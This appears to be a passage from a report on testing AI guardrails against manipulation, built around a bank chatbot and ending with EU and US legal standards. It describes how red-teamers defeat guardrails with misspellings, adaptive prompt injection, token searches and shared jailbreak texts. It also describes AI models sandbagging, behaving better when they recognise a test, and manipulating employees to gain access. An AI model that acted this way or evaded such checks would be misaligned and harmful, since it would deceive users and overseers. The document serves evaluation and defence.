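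## Testing guardrails against people who try to defeat them

The designers of the safeguards described so far mostly chose their own test conditions, and few of those tests changed in response to the safeguard. In real use, a company that wants its chatbot to sell a fund can keep rewriting the system prompt until the guardrail's warnings stop. Red-teamers try to find out how long that would take. Most published red-teaming concerns guardrails that block dangerous content or stop outsiders from hijacking a system, but it still shows how misleading a good score can be.

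### Scores on a fixed set of prompts

A static test scores a guardrail on prompts written before the test began. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave ten publicly available guardrail models 1,445 prompts, of which 935 should be blocked and 510 allowed. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified the most prompts correctly, at 85.3%.

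Most of the prompts came from published collections, but 145 were new. Qwen3Guard got 91.0% of the published prompts right and only 33.8% of the new ones. Its training data may have included the published prompts, or very similar ones. Young can't confirm this and notes that the new prompts may be a different kind of request.

The two sets also contain different shares of harmless prompts, about 38% in the published set and 7% in the new one. A guardrail that allows nearly everything would therefore score much lower on the new set without being any worse at recognising harm. Calculated from Young's totals, Qwen3Guard's accuracy on harmful prompts alone still fell from about 90% to between 29% and 36%. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8% overall, but it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set, so its apparent drop comes almost entirely from the smaller share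 of harmless prompts in the new set.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. Young's attack categories include a plea for a late refund after a grandmother's death and a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and a guardrail may well be right to allow both.

Young concludes that guardrails should be judged mainly by how little their scores drop on new prompts. A buyer would learn more from the score on new prompts itself, with missed attacks and false alarms reported separately, because a useless guardrail can also have a small drop. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, which is about what random guessing would score.

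Testers can also use harmless prompts to find out why a guardrail scores well. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 models for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They used 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, and altered both sets in the same ways, some as small as one spelling mistake per keyword. When they picked the most effective misspelling for each unsafe prompt, Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded guardrail at the time, missed 20 of them instead of 1.

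IBM's four Granite Guardian models missed at most 5. However, one of them flagged between 40% and 62% of the misspelled safe prompts, depending on the kind of mistake, compared with 3% of the originals. It seems to have learned partly to flag unusual text. If the bank used it, it would block ordinary questions from customers who type badly.

The same four models missed at most 2% of the unsafe prompts when tested against one published attack. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the attack but kept its logic, the models missed between 29% and 98%. The researchers suspect that IBM had trained the models on the original attack or something like it. A guardrail's success against a well-known attack is therefore poor evidence that it will catch a reworded version.

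Bassani and Sanchez say their results have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows a weakness, but a good score doesn't show that the guardrail would work on subtler prompts. Even on prompts like the ones tested, a guardrail with a perfect score on 100 could still have a miss rate of about 3%.

### Attackers who can try again

In an adaptive test, the tester studies the guardrail, sees what gets through and changes approach. More attempts alone make a large difference. Bassani and Sanchez combined 100 unsafe requests with 84 texts that people had shared online for getting round safety rules. The guardrail Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of the resulting prompts on average, but every request got past it with at least one of the 84 texts.

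The average and the worst case differ so much because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters a great deal for a hidden sales goal, because a company that finds one system prompt that gets past the guardrail can use it with every customer.

Attackers can also learn from their failures. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven published defences against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. On a small Qwen model, the most successful fixed attack against each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful attack that a program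 revised after observing how the agent responded. On a Llama model, the increase was 11.5 percentage points.

These figures may overstate how much adapting helps attackers. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, because testing all of them would have cost too much. Fixed attacks might also have done better on those 40, so a cleaner comparison would run both kinds on the same cases. Still, some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks failed in up to half of the adaptive cases, and the choice of cases seems unlikely to explain all of that. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks.

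Training a defence on the attacks a red team finds can leave it vulnerable to other kinds. When He and colleagues trained a model on automatically generated attacks, it resisted attacks like those in its training data, but the success rate of an unfamiliar kind rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The attack generator had mostly produced variations on two patterns that worked.

The researchers then rewarded the generator for variety and trained the model to check whether each action followed from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks succeeded against this version only about 3% of the time on one model and 4% on the other. That is a good result, but the same team designed the defence and ran the attacks. Attacks by an outside team that had never seen the training data would be stronger evidence.

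### Why a result needs a threat model

A threat model specifies who is trying to defeat a system, what they can see and change, how much effort they can put in, and what they want to achieve. Without one, readers can't tell whether "blocks 95% of attacks" refers to attacks by a curious customer with five minutes or by a company with a team of engineers.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have a complete copy of the model, those who see its numerical scores as well as its outputs, and those who see only its outputs. An attacker's level of access can determine whether a result matters. In one of Bassani and Sanchez's tests, a program used the guardrails' internal calculations to search for tokens (words or pieces of words) to add to unsafe prompts. Adding one token got the prompts past the guardrails 44.5% of the time on average, and adding four did so at least 81% of the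 time for every model.

A customer who sees only the bank's chat window couldn't run that search directly. But anyone can download Llama Guard and run it on a copy, and the bank has full access to whatever guardrail it installs. The result is therefore much more worrying if the bank might be the attacker.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the attacker's goal. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), distinguishes how often attacks get past the guardrail from how often they make the whole system produce something harmful. The second rate can be much lower, because the model behind the guardrail may still refuse. Similarly, a guilt trip might get past the bank's guardrail but have no effect on Ana.

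The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* concerns safeguards against users who try to elicit harmful information or actions from a model. A guardrail against manipulation protects the user, so testers need to look for attackers other than the user.

### Where the pressure to manipulate comes from

The pressure can come from the company that runs the chatbot, from the way developers train it, or from the user's own distress.

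| Source of pressure | Access | Effort available | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a hidden sales goal | Writes the system prompt, reads the replies and warnings, may control the guardrail | Weeks of staff time | More sales without more warnings |
| Training for engagement | Changes the model itself | Thousands of automatic updates | More return visits or better ratings |
| User in distress | Reads the replies and decides what to write next | Hours of conversation, perhaps every day | Reassurance or agreement |

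The company is the most familiar kind of attacker. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) cites reports of mental health apps instructed to promote drug sales without telling users that this was advertising. A guardrail that passes a test with one version of a company's instructions might fail with another. The open-source models that Jiang and colleagues tested pushed the company's option in 69.3% of replies when the prompt offered points for success and told the model to consider the customer's fears, but in 26.2% when it told the model to hide the goal.

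Jiang and colleagues' detectors of exploitative replies still had about a 90% probability of ranking an exploitative push above an ordinary one when the goal was hidden. That probability fell by only about 3 points when another model reworded the replies while avoiding the most revealing phrases. These results are encouraging, but nobody revised the prompts or replies in response to the detectors' output, so the tests don't show how well the detectors would work against a company that did.

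Training for engagement can have the same effect as an adaptive attacker, even if nobody intends it. If a guardrail blocks obvious guilt trips while training rewards return visits, training may reinforce subtler tactics that the guardrail misses. Something like this happened in experiments by Williams and colleagues, where a filter removed lies about bookings and the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking. To find this problem, the tester has to train a copy of the chatbot for engagement with the guardrail in place and then look for new kinds of manipulation, because adding the guardrail to a finished model won't reveal them.

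A distressed user may get past a guardrail, usually without meaning to defeat it. Someone who desperately wants to hear that his family is against him may ask again after every careful answer, dismiss the warnings, and complain that they make him feel worse. If he can turn the guardrail off, he may do so because he prefers the flattery. Testers need long conversations in which the user persists like this, and for ethical reasons they should begin with scripts and simulated users.

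In all three cases, the guardrail may face a form of manipulation that its designers didn't list. Srivastav and colleagues tested how much this matters. They made small models produce both clean replies and replies with ten kinds of hidden influence, such as invented consensus and covert advertising. They asked language models to detect the influence, giving them either a description of the kind to look for or only a general prompt about manipulation.

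OpenAI's o3 missed 22% of the manipulative replies when it was given a description of the specific kind of manipulation, and 52% without it. With descriptions of all ten kinds at once, it missed 33%. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% without the description, but it also flagged 66% of the clean replies. These models are now old, but with the general prompt, the newer GPT-5.4 missed 27%, compared with 20% for GPT-4.1.

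The influence in this experiment was overt and confined to a single reply, so manipulation in real use would probably be harder to guard against. If the bank's testers try only the cues on its list and tell the judge which one to look for, they will overestimate how well the guardrail works.

### A red-team for a manipulation guardrail

To test whether the guardrail catches a hidden sales goal, the bank could give an outside team two weeks and up to 1,000 attempts to rewrite the chatbot's system prompt. The team would try to sell the fund to as many simulated customers as possible without triggering warnings, and it would see which replies the guardrail flagged. The bank would have to keep the guardrail unchanged throughout, or the final score would combine results from different versions.

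The highest score among 1,000 prompts will be partly due to luck. The team should rerun its ten best prompts on new scenarios and report those results. It should also test these prompts on a few volunteers who have agreed to talk to a chatbot that may try to influence them, with no real savings at stake.

The testers also need conversations with an honest chatbot, with and without the guardrail. People who can't see the guardrail's verdicts should label the replies. The main measures are then:

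miss rate = manipulative replies let through ÷ all manipulative replies

false-alarm rate = honest replies flagged ÷ all honest replies

lost usefulness = share of customers helped without the guardrail − share helped with it

A guardrail's false alarm rate may not show how much usefulness is lost. Suppose the guardrail flags 5% of honest replies, but the share of customers who can correctly state the fund's exit fee afterwards falls from 90% to 82%. The warnings may have made people distrust answers that the guardrail didn't flag. Wang and colleagues also count the extra waiting time, which can make people give up.

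He and colleagues measure usefulness both during attacks and in conversations without them. A defence that stops an attack by abandoning the user's task still fails the user. If the bank's guardrail replaces a pushy reply with an apology, Ana avoids the pressure but still doesn't know the fees.

Testers should also break down the miss rate by type of customer. On the open-source models, one of Jiang and colleagues' detectors missed 15.0% to 28.6% of exploitative pushes aimed at customers who had disclosed a vulnerability. It missed 8.1% to 15.8% for customers who had said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. The researchers suggest flagging replies to vulnerable customers more readily. This would catch more manipulation, but those customers would also receive more mistaken warnings.

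Young found another failure that these rates could miss. Two guardrails answered prompts instead of classifying them, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. One wrote a fake news article instead of blocking the request. If the bank's guardrail writes warnings to customers, the red team should check that nobody can turn those messages into another sales pitch.

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) measured how well a "warden" protects users from manipulation and how much usefulness is lost. The warden is a second language model that follows a conversation and privately advises the user if it detects manipulation. In a preregistered study with 120 participants, a chatbot with a hidden goal steered 65.4% of decisions without the warden and 30.4% with it. With the warden, the success rate of genuine interactions fell by 8.6 points.

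Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. If 1 in 100 conversations involved a hidden goal, the warden would prevent about 35 steered decisions in 10,000 conversations but cause about 850 genuine interactions to fail. The two numbers would be equal if about one conversation in five were manipulative. A steered decision may do far more harm than ignored good advice, so the warden could be worth having even if manipulation is rarer than that. But a company that knew how the warden worked might find a way to steer more than 30.4% of decisions.

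### Guardrails that only raise the cost

A guardrail that a determined attacker can defeat may still be worth having, because many attackers will give up. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks (general ways of getting around a model's safety rules) in every system it tested. But the time its red-teamers needed to find one rose from minutes with an earlier generation of models to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase according to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

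Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as computationally secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. That is a reasonable standard for claiming that an attack is impossible. A defence that fails this standard can still be useful, because some attackers don't have a day.

How much it helps to make an attack harder depends on the attacker. The extra effort might deter a swindler who hopes to cheat a few people, but it is less likely to deter the bank. If 10,000 extra customers buy the fund and each brings in $20 a year, the bank earns $200,000 a year, far more than a few hours of an engineer's time would cost. Training for engagement searches automatically for ways past the guardrail, so a harder attack may only take more computing time. Having to ask several times gives a distressed user more chances to stop, although repeated refusals might also make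 things worse.

Testing a guardrail of this kind can support a claim about how much effort is needed to defeat it. For example, the bank might say that an outside team with control of the system prompt worked for 80 hours without finding a prompt that raised fund purchases by more than 2 points while triggering warnings in fewer than 1% of conversations. This is much more informative than saying that the guardrail prevents manipulation, and another team could show that it overstates the effort needed by finding such a prompt sooner.

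However, 80 hours is only one team's result, and a more skilled or luckier team might succeed in ten. The bank should have several teams try independently and report the shortest time. It would also need to repeat the test as automated attackers improve, or as soon as somebody publishes a working prompt, which others could copy in minutes.

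## Building the case and meeting legal standards

Suppose the bank has inspected its chatbot's memory, counted guilt trips, run a trial with customers and paid an outside team to attack the guardrail. It still has to explain how these results support a claim about manipulation. A safety case is a structured argument that sets out the claim, the evidence, and why the evidence supports the claim.

The argument is necessary because evidence rarely matches a claim exactly. If the bank cites 30,000 clean test conversations to show that its chatbot seldom invents deadlines, it is assuming that the test conversations resemble real ones, that its LLM judge would have flagged an invented deadline, and that the chatbot didn't recognise the test. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and the bank can test some of them, for instance by planting invented deadlines to check the judge. It should list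 the rest as unresolved and narrow the claim where it can. If all the tests were in English, the claim shouldn't cover conversations in Spanish.

### Unable to manipulate, or unwilling

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, adapt safety cases to manipulation. They are concerned with AI systems that work inside the company that built them and might talk employees into giving them more access. A developer could argue that such a system is unable to manipulate people, or that the developer can trust it not to try. (They also describe a third argument, based on control measures around the system.)

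Evaluators can argue inability directly by giving the model a reason to manipulate people and showing that it fails. Realistic tests need human participants. Evaluators also have to overcome the model's reluctance, for example by using a version without safety training, because a model that refuses to manipulate people may still be able to. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example of a suitable standard, 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, evaluators would need about 4,600 attempts at each task without a single success, and as many participants if nobody takes part twice.

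The indirect version takes less work. Evaluators use benchmarks to show that the model lacks a skill that manipulation requires, such as strategic planning, awareness of its own situation, or the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Dassanayake and colleagues consider this weaker, because it assumes that every way of manipulating someone depends on the missing skill. That assumption is wrong for a sales chatbot, which can manipulate a customer by inventing a deadline in one sentence, with no planning.

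A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can check for this by adding random noise to the model's parameters. A model that lacks the skill should gradually get worse, while one hiding it often improves at first because the noise disrupts the hiding. Dassanayake and colleagues caution that such checks can't yet give complete assurance.

They thought that companies could still rely on inability arguments for the models of 2025, which were unlikely to manage an advanced attack on their developer. For consumer products, the argument was weak even then. In the Gemini trial, a chatbot instructed to steer people changed their beliefs and, in the finance domain, what they did with their money. A bank using such a model can't credibly claim that the model is unable to manipulate customers. It can still argue that its system is unable to do something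 specific, such as use confidences that the system never stored.

The trustworthiness argument is that the system could manipulate people but won't. One kind of evidence comes from honeypots, simulated situations that give the model an opportunity and an incentive to misbehave. Evaluators might invent an employee with useful passwords and an obvious emotional weakness, then see whether the model tries to exploit the employee. An attempt counts against the system even if it fails. Another kind of evidence comes from training records, which may show that manipulative behaviour was consistently penalised and became rarer.

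Dassanayake and colleagues judge current methods of showing trustworthiness to be "largely insufficient". A model that recognises a honeypot may behave well only for that reason, and one that knows it is in training may learn to hide unwanted behaviour instead of losing it. They would use results from these methods to support another argument, but not as the only basis for a safety case. That still seems right in late 2026, given how much Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell when it was told in a prompt that it was being tested.

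In a consumer product, the company needs to be trustworthy too. Even if the bank's chatbot has no aims of its own, it may push the fund because a sales manager rewrote its instructions. A safety case for the chatbot should show who can edit the system prompt, include a dated record of every edit, and state whether sales figures influence which version customers get.

### A worked case: advice that doesn't favour the owner

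Suppose the bank wants to claim that its chatbot doesn't steer users towards the bank's own products. Ziosi and colleagues stress that risk management should begin with a system's intended use and its foreseeable misuse, and note that most organisations don't systematically list the misuse. Here, the obvious misuse is by the bank's own sales staff. A claim with a clear scope might be:

> When adult customers ask in English about savings or investments, version 4 of the chatbot will not steer them towards the bank's own products, even if sales staff rewrite its system prompt. This claim covers the first three months after release and excludes attacks by outsiders.

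"Steer" still needs a definition. Higher sales alone don't prove steering, because the bank's fund may be the best choice for some customers. In a more direct test, the tester gives the chatbot the same simulated customer and the same two funds twice, telling it the first time that the bank owns fund A and the second time that a competitor does.

steering = share of replies recommending A when the bank owns it − share recommending A when a competitor owns it

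If the chatbot recommends A in 62% of replies when the bank owns it and 50% when a competitor does, ownership raises the recommendation rate by 12 percentage points. The bank might limit this effect to 2 points. If recommendation rates are near 50% and ownership has no real effect, the bank would need roughly 7,700 varied conversations for each owner to have an 80% chance of showing that the chatbot meets the limit. Simulated customers make a test of this size practical.

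The swap test would miss a chatbot that favours whatever features the bank's products happen to have, or one that recommends fairly but uses false urgency to close the sale. The bank therefore needs more sub-claims. It can take several from the criteria for AI financial products published by Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products. For example, the product should not use fabricated urgency, false scarcity or manufactured social proof, or exploit a customer's financial anxiety or past losses to increase sales pressure. It should give equivalent answers to questions with the same meaning, and stick to a correct answer when the customer repeats the question more insistently.

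The bank would have to add rates and sample sizes to these criteria, and it should tighten one of them. Consumer Reports objects to framing, anchoring and defaults that steer people to higher-margin products "without disclosure", so a bank could arguably comply by disclosing the practice and continuing it. Another criterion rules out tailoring the substance of advice to preferences inferred from earlier conversations. That would stop the chatbot from exploiting Ana's habits but, if read carelessly, would also stop it from considering that she needs her savings back by spring.

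The table shows a possible set of sub-claims and what the bank would have to redo after each kind of change.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | New model | New prompt | New memory feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership changes recommendations by less than 2 points | Swap test | Redo | Redo | Redo with past conversations included |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations contain false urgency, scarcity or popularity | Count of cues, with planted cases to check the judge | Redo | Redo | Redo over several sessions |
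| Anxious customers get no extra sales pressure | Pairs of messages that differ only in the worry disclosed | Redo | Redo | Redo with the worry disclosed a session earlier |
| Rewording or insisting doesn't change the advice | Reworded and repeated questions | Redo | Redo | Redo |
| Nothing a customer confides reaches later sessions | Inspection of data flows, planted facts | Keep if data flows are unchanged | Check what data the prompt brings in | Redo |
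| Sales staff can't easily get round the guardrail | Outside red team with control of the prompt | Redo | Keep | Redo |
| Customers buy the bank's products at most 1 point more often than readers of a neutral leaflet | Randomised trial | Redo | Depends on the change | Redo |

The red-team result can still hold when the prompt changes because the team was already free to write any prompt. The trial result is harder to keep current. Even a trial that only has to rule out extra purchases needs about 20,000 people per group, so the bank can't repeat it every time someone edits a sentence in the prompt.

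One compromise is to rerun the cheap tests after every edit and repeat the trial only if their results change by more than a preset amount. But the cheap tests may miss a real change. In the Gemini trial, replies with far fewer cues changed people's political opinions about as much as replies with more. The swap test looks more promising because it measures the recommendation itself, although nobody has shown that it predicts what customers buy. A better solution for a large bank is to keep the trial running by continuing to give the leaflet to a small, randomly chosen share of customers. A smaller company could state which version it tested and when, and stop making the outcome claim after a major change.

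A supplier's upgrade can change the underlying model without any decision by the bank, and upgrades don't reliably improve a model's behaviour. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested how willing new models were to argue for things like radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved and almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly any persuasion request, without any attempt to trick it.

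Some doubts would remain even if every test went well. To address the suspicion that its leaflet is slanted, the bank can have a consumer group write it. It can make its tests harder to recognise by replaying real conversations, but the chatbot might still identify some of them as tests. Unless the bank recruits enough vulnerable customers, such as the recently bereaved, the safety case should list the possibility of a strong effect on them as an unresolved doubt.

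### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI practices since 2 February 2025. The European Commission adopted guidelines on the bans two days later, but Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes that they aren't binding. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions for the ban in Article 5(1)(a), all of which must hold:

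- A company places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim at a material distortion of people's behaviour, or cause one. This means that they appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

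The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The ban doesn't require human intent to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully". The guidelines make an exception for incidental results if the company took appropriate steps to prevent them, so a good safety case could also help the bank legally.

Suppose the bank's chatbot makes Ana feel guilty and she buys a fund that costs her an extra $50 a year. The guilt trip could well count as a manipulative technique, and it may have changed her decision, but it is more doubtful that the harm was significant. Under the guidelines, that depends on the harm's severity, scale, cumulative effects, duration and reversibility, and on the person's vulnerability. A regulator might find the harm significant if thousands of customers lost $50 every year, but the individual effects also have to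 be significant. A chatbot can manipulate people without breaking the ban, so compliance with Article 5 is poor evidence that a design prevents manipulation.

The causal link is also hard to establish for one person. If 30% of chatbot users and 20% of leaflet readers buy the fund, and the chatbot puts nobody off, then a third of the chatbot users who bought it did so because of the chatbot. The trial can't show whether Ana is one of them, but it can show that the chatbot is likely to change decisions. That seems more relevant, because the ban also covers harm that is reasonably likely but hasn't occurred. In EU consumer law, on which the guidelines draw, it is enough that a practice is likely to influence an average consumer's decision. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the average-consumer standard is less useful when a system tailors its messages to each person.

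Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Material distortion and significant harm are again conditions. One example in the guidelines is an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. A chatbot that presses harder on customers in debt would come closer to this. Bereavement isn't on the list, but Article 5(1)(a) can cover people with other vulnerabilities.

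Neither ban requires a company to prove in advance that its product is free of manipulation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) places more of the burden on developers, but only those that sign it and whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

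A developer that signs the Code must set out and justify its criteria for acceptable risk, carry out a full assessment before release, and reduce any unacceptable risk. If a safeguard becomes materially less effective, or a model's capabilities or propensities change materially, the developer must review its safety framework, but it doesn't have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

The Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers (quoted in European Partnership for Democracy, 2025). It is meant for something like an AI-run election campaign, although a chatbot with millions of users could arguably qualify. The Code applies to models, not the products built on them. It would require the supplier of the bank's model to assess that model, including how other companies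 might foreseeably use it, but would not require the bank to assess its chatbot. Signatories are still working out the details. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a Commission taskforce meeting on how companies should identify manipulation scenarios.

### Developers' own thresholds

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), sets a "critical capability level" for it. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially. xAI also assesses harmful manipulation, according to its *Grok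 4.20 System Card* (2026).

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level. Like the larger Gemini trial, the supporting study of 610 people in the UK compared a steering chatbot against cards. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards on most measures. It also produced manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without instructions to persuade. However, the two models did not differ significantly in how effectively they changed people's minds.

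That is weak evidence that the newer model was no more effective. At most 421 people talked to each model, so for an outcome that about half of people show, the study would often have missed a difference of less than 10 percentage points. But Google also based its conclusion on finding that the results were not close to its alert thresholds, which are meant to warn before a model reaches the critical level.

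Google's rule for uncertain cases is stricter than the legal bans. If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as though the model may have reached it. This makes the developer responsible for producing the evidence, and a regulator could sensibly adopt the same rule.

The threshold is of little use to the bank because it concerns severe, large-scale harm from misuse. A model that stays below it may still push individual customers into bad purchases. Google's April update introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm in some areas, but not for manipulation. The framework requires a safety case only when a model reaches a critical level, so Google didn't need one for manipulation after reporting that level as "not reached". The framework also focuses on outcome harm rather than process harm.

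The result also applies only to the model tested. A bank that has moved to a Gemini 4 model shouldn't cite the Gemini 3 Pro study as evidence about its chatbot. Google reassesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities, or performs materially better, in a way that could undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, explicitly addresses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its section on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A claim that a model is unable to manipulate needs the same checks.

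### Advertising claims in the United States

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it, so finding evidence after a complaint isn't enough. Under the FTC's 1984 policy statement on substantiation, the amount of evidence needed depends on the product, the type of claim, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing the evidence, and what experts in the field consider adequate. An advertiser that mentions a particular level of proof, such as a clinical trial, must have at least that much.

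The FTC has applied this requirement to AI products. The closest case to a claim of "no manipulation" involved IntelliVision, which advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked the evidence to support that claim. The settlement barred the company from making such claims without competent and reliable testing.

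Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged in 2025 that the detector was trained mainly on academic writing and was right only 53% of the time on general text. A bank that tested its chatbot on students and advertised the result to pensioners would similarly be applying the result beyond the group it tested. In an earlier case, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

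All three cases ended in settlements and none concerned manipulation, so they don't establish how much evidence a company would need to advertise that its design prevents manipulation. Under the FTC's factors, a claim about financial advice should need more evidence than a claim about restaurant tips, because a false claim could cost customers their savings. Because the evidence requirement applies to objective claims, a company can avoid it by saying something too vague to test, such as "we put your autonomy first". The bank's precise claim about ownership and purchases is more useful to customers, but easier for the FTC to challenge.

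### Who can afford the evidence

Demanding a trial of every design would favour large companies, since an independent designer with 2,000 users can't put 20,000 people in each group. Trials also take time. Delaying a warning that helps people resist sales pressure for a year could do more harm than releasing it with some doubt about how well it works.

These are good reasons not to require the same trial from everyone, but a strong claim still needs evidence. A small designer can make a more limited claim: "We store no conversations. We found no false urgency in 3,000 test conversations, so the rate is probably below 0.1%. We haven't measured the effect on users." That statement is honest and useful if the designer also reports how many planted cases the judge caught. The warning's inventor can likewise release it as experimental, run the trial while people use it, and wait for the results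 before claiming that it works.

The FTC considers the cost of evidence, and the EU Code provides for proportionate assessment and simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies. Some trials are also affordable. If a chatbot has no effect on opinions, showing that it doesn't shift them more than 2 points towards a product takes roughly 3,000 participants in total. Paying them $5 each would cost about $15,000.

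Companies that make modest claims may still lose customers to those that make bold ones. If one company says its chatbot "can't manipulate you" and another reports an upper bound of 0.1%, many people will choose the first. Small designers who report their evidence honestly therefore benefit when regulators act against competitors who don't.

Making a more modest claim works less well when the product itself could do serious harm. Admitting that a companion chatbot for suicidal teenagers is untested doesn't make it safer. Even a small company should have evidence of how such a product affects users before releasing it. If the company can't afford to collect that evidence, it should find a partner who can or build something less risky.
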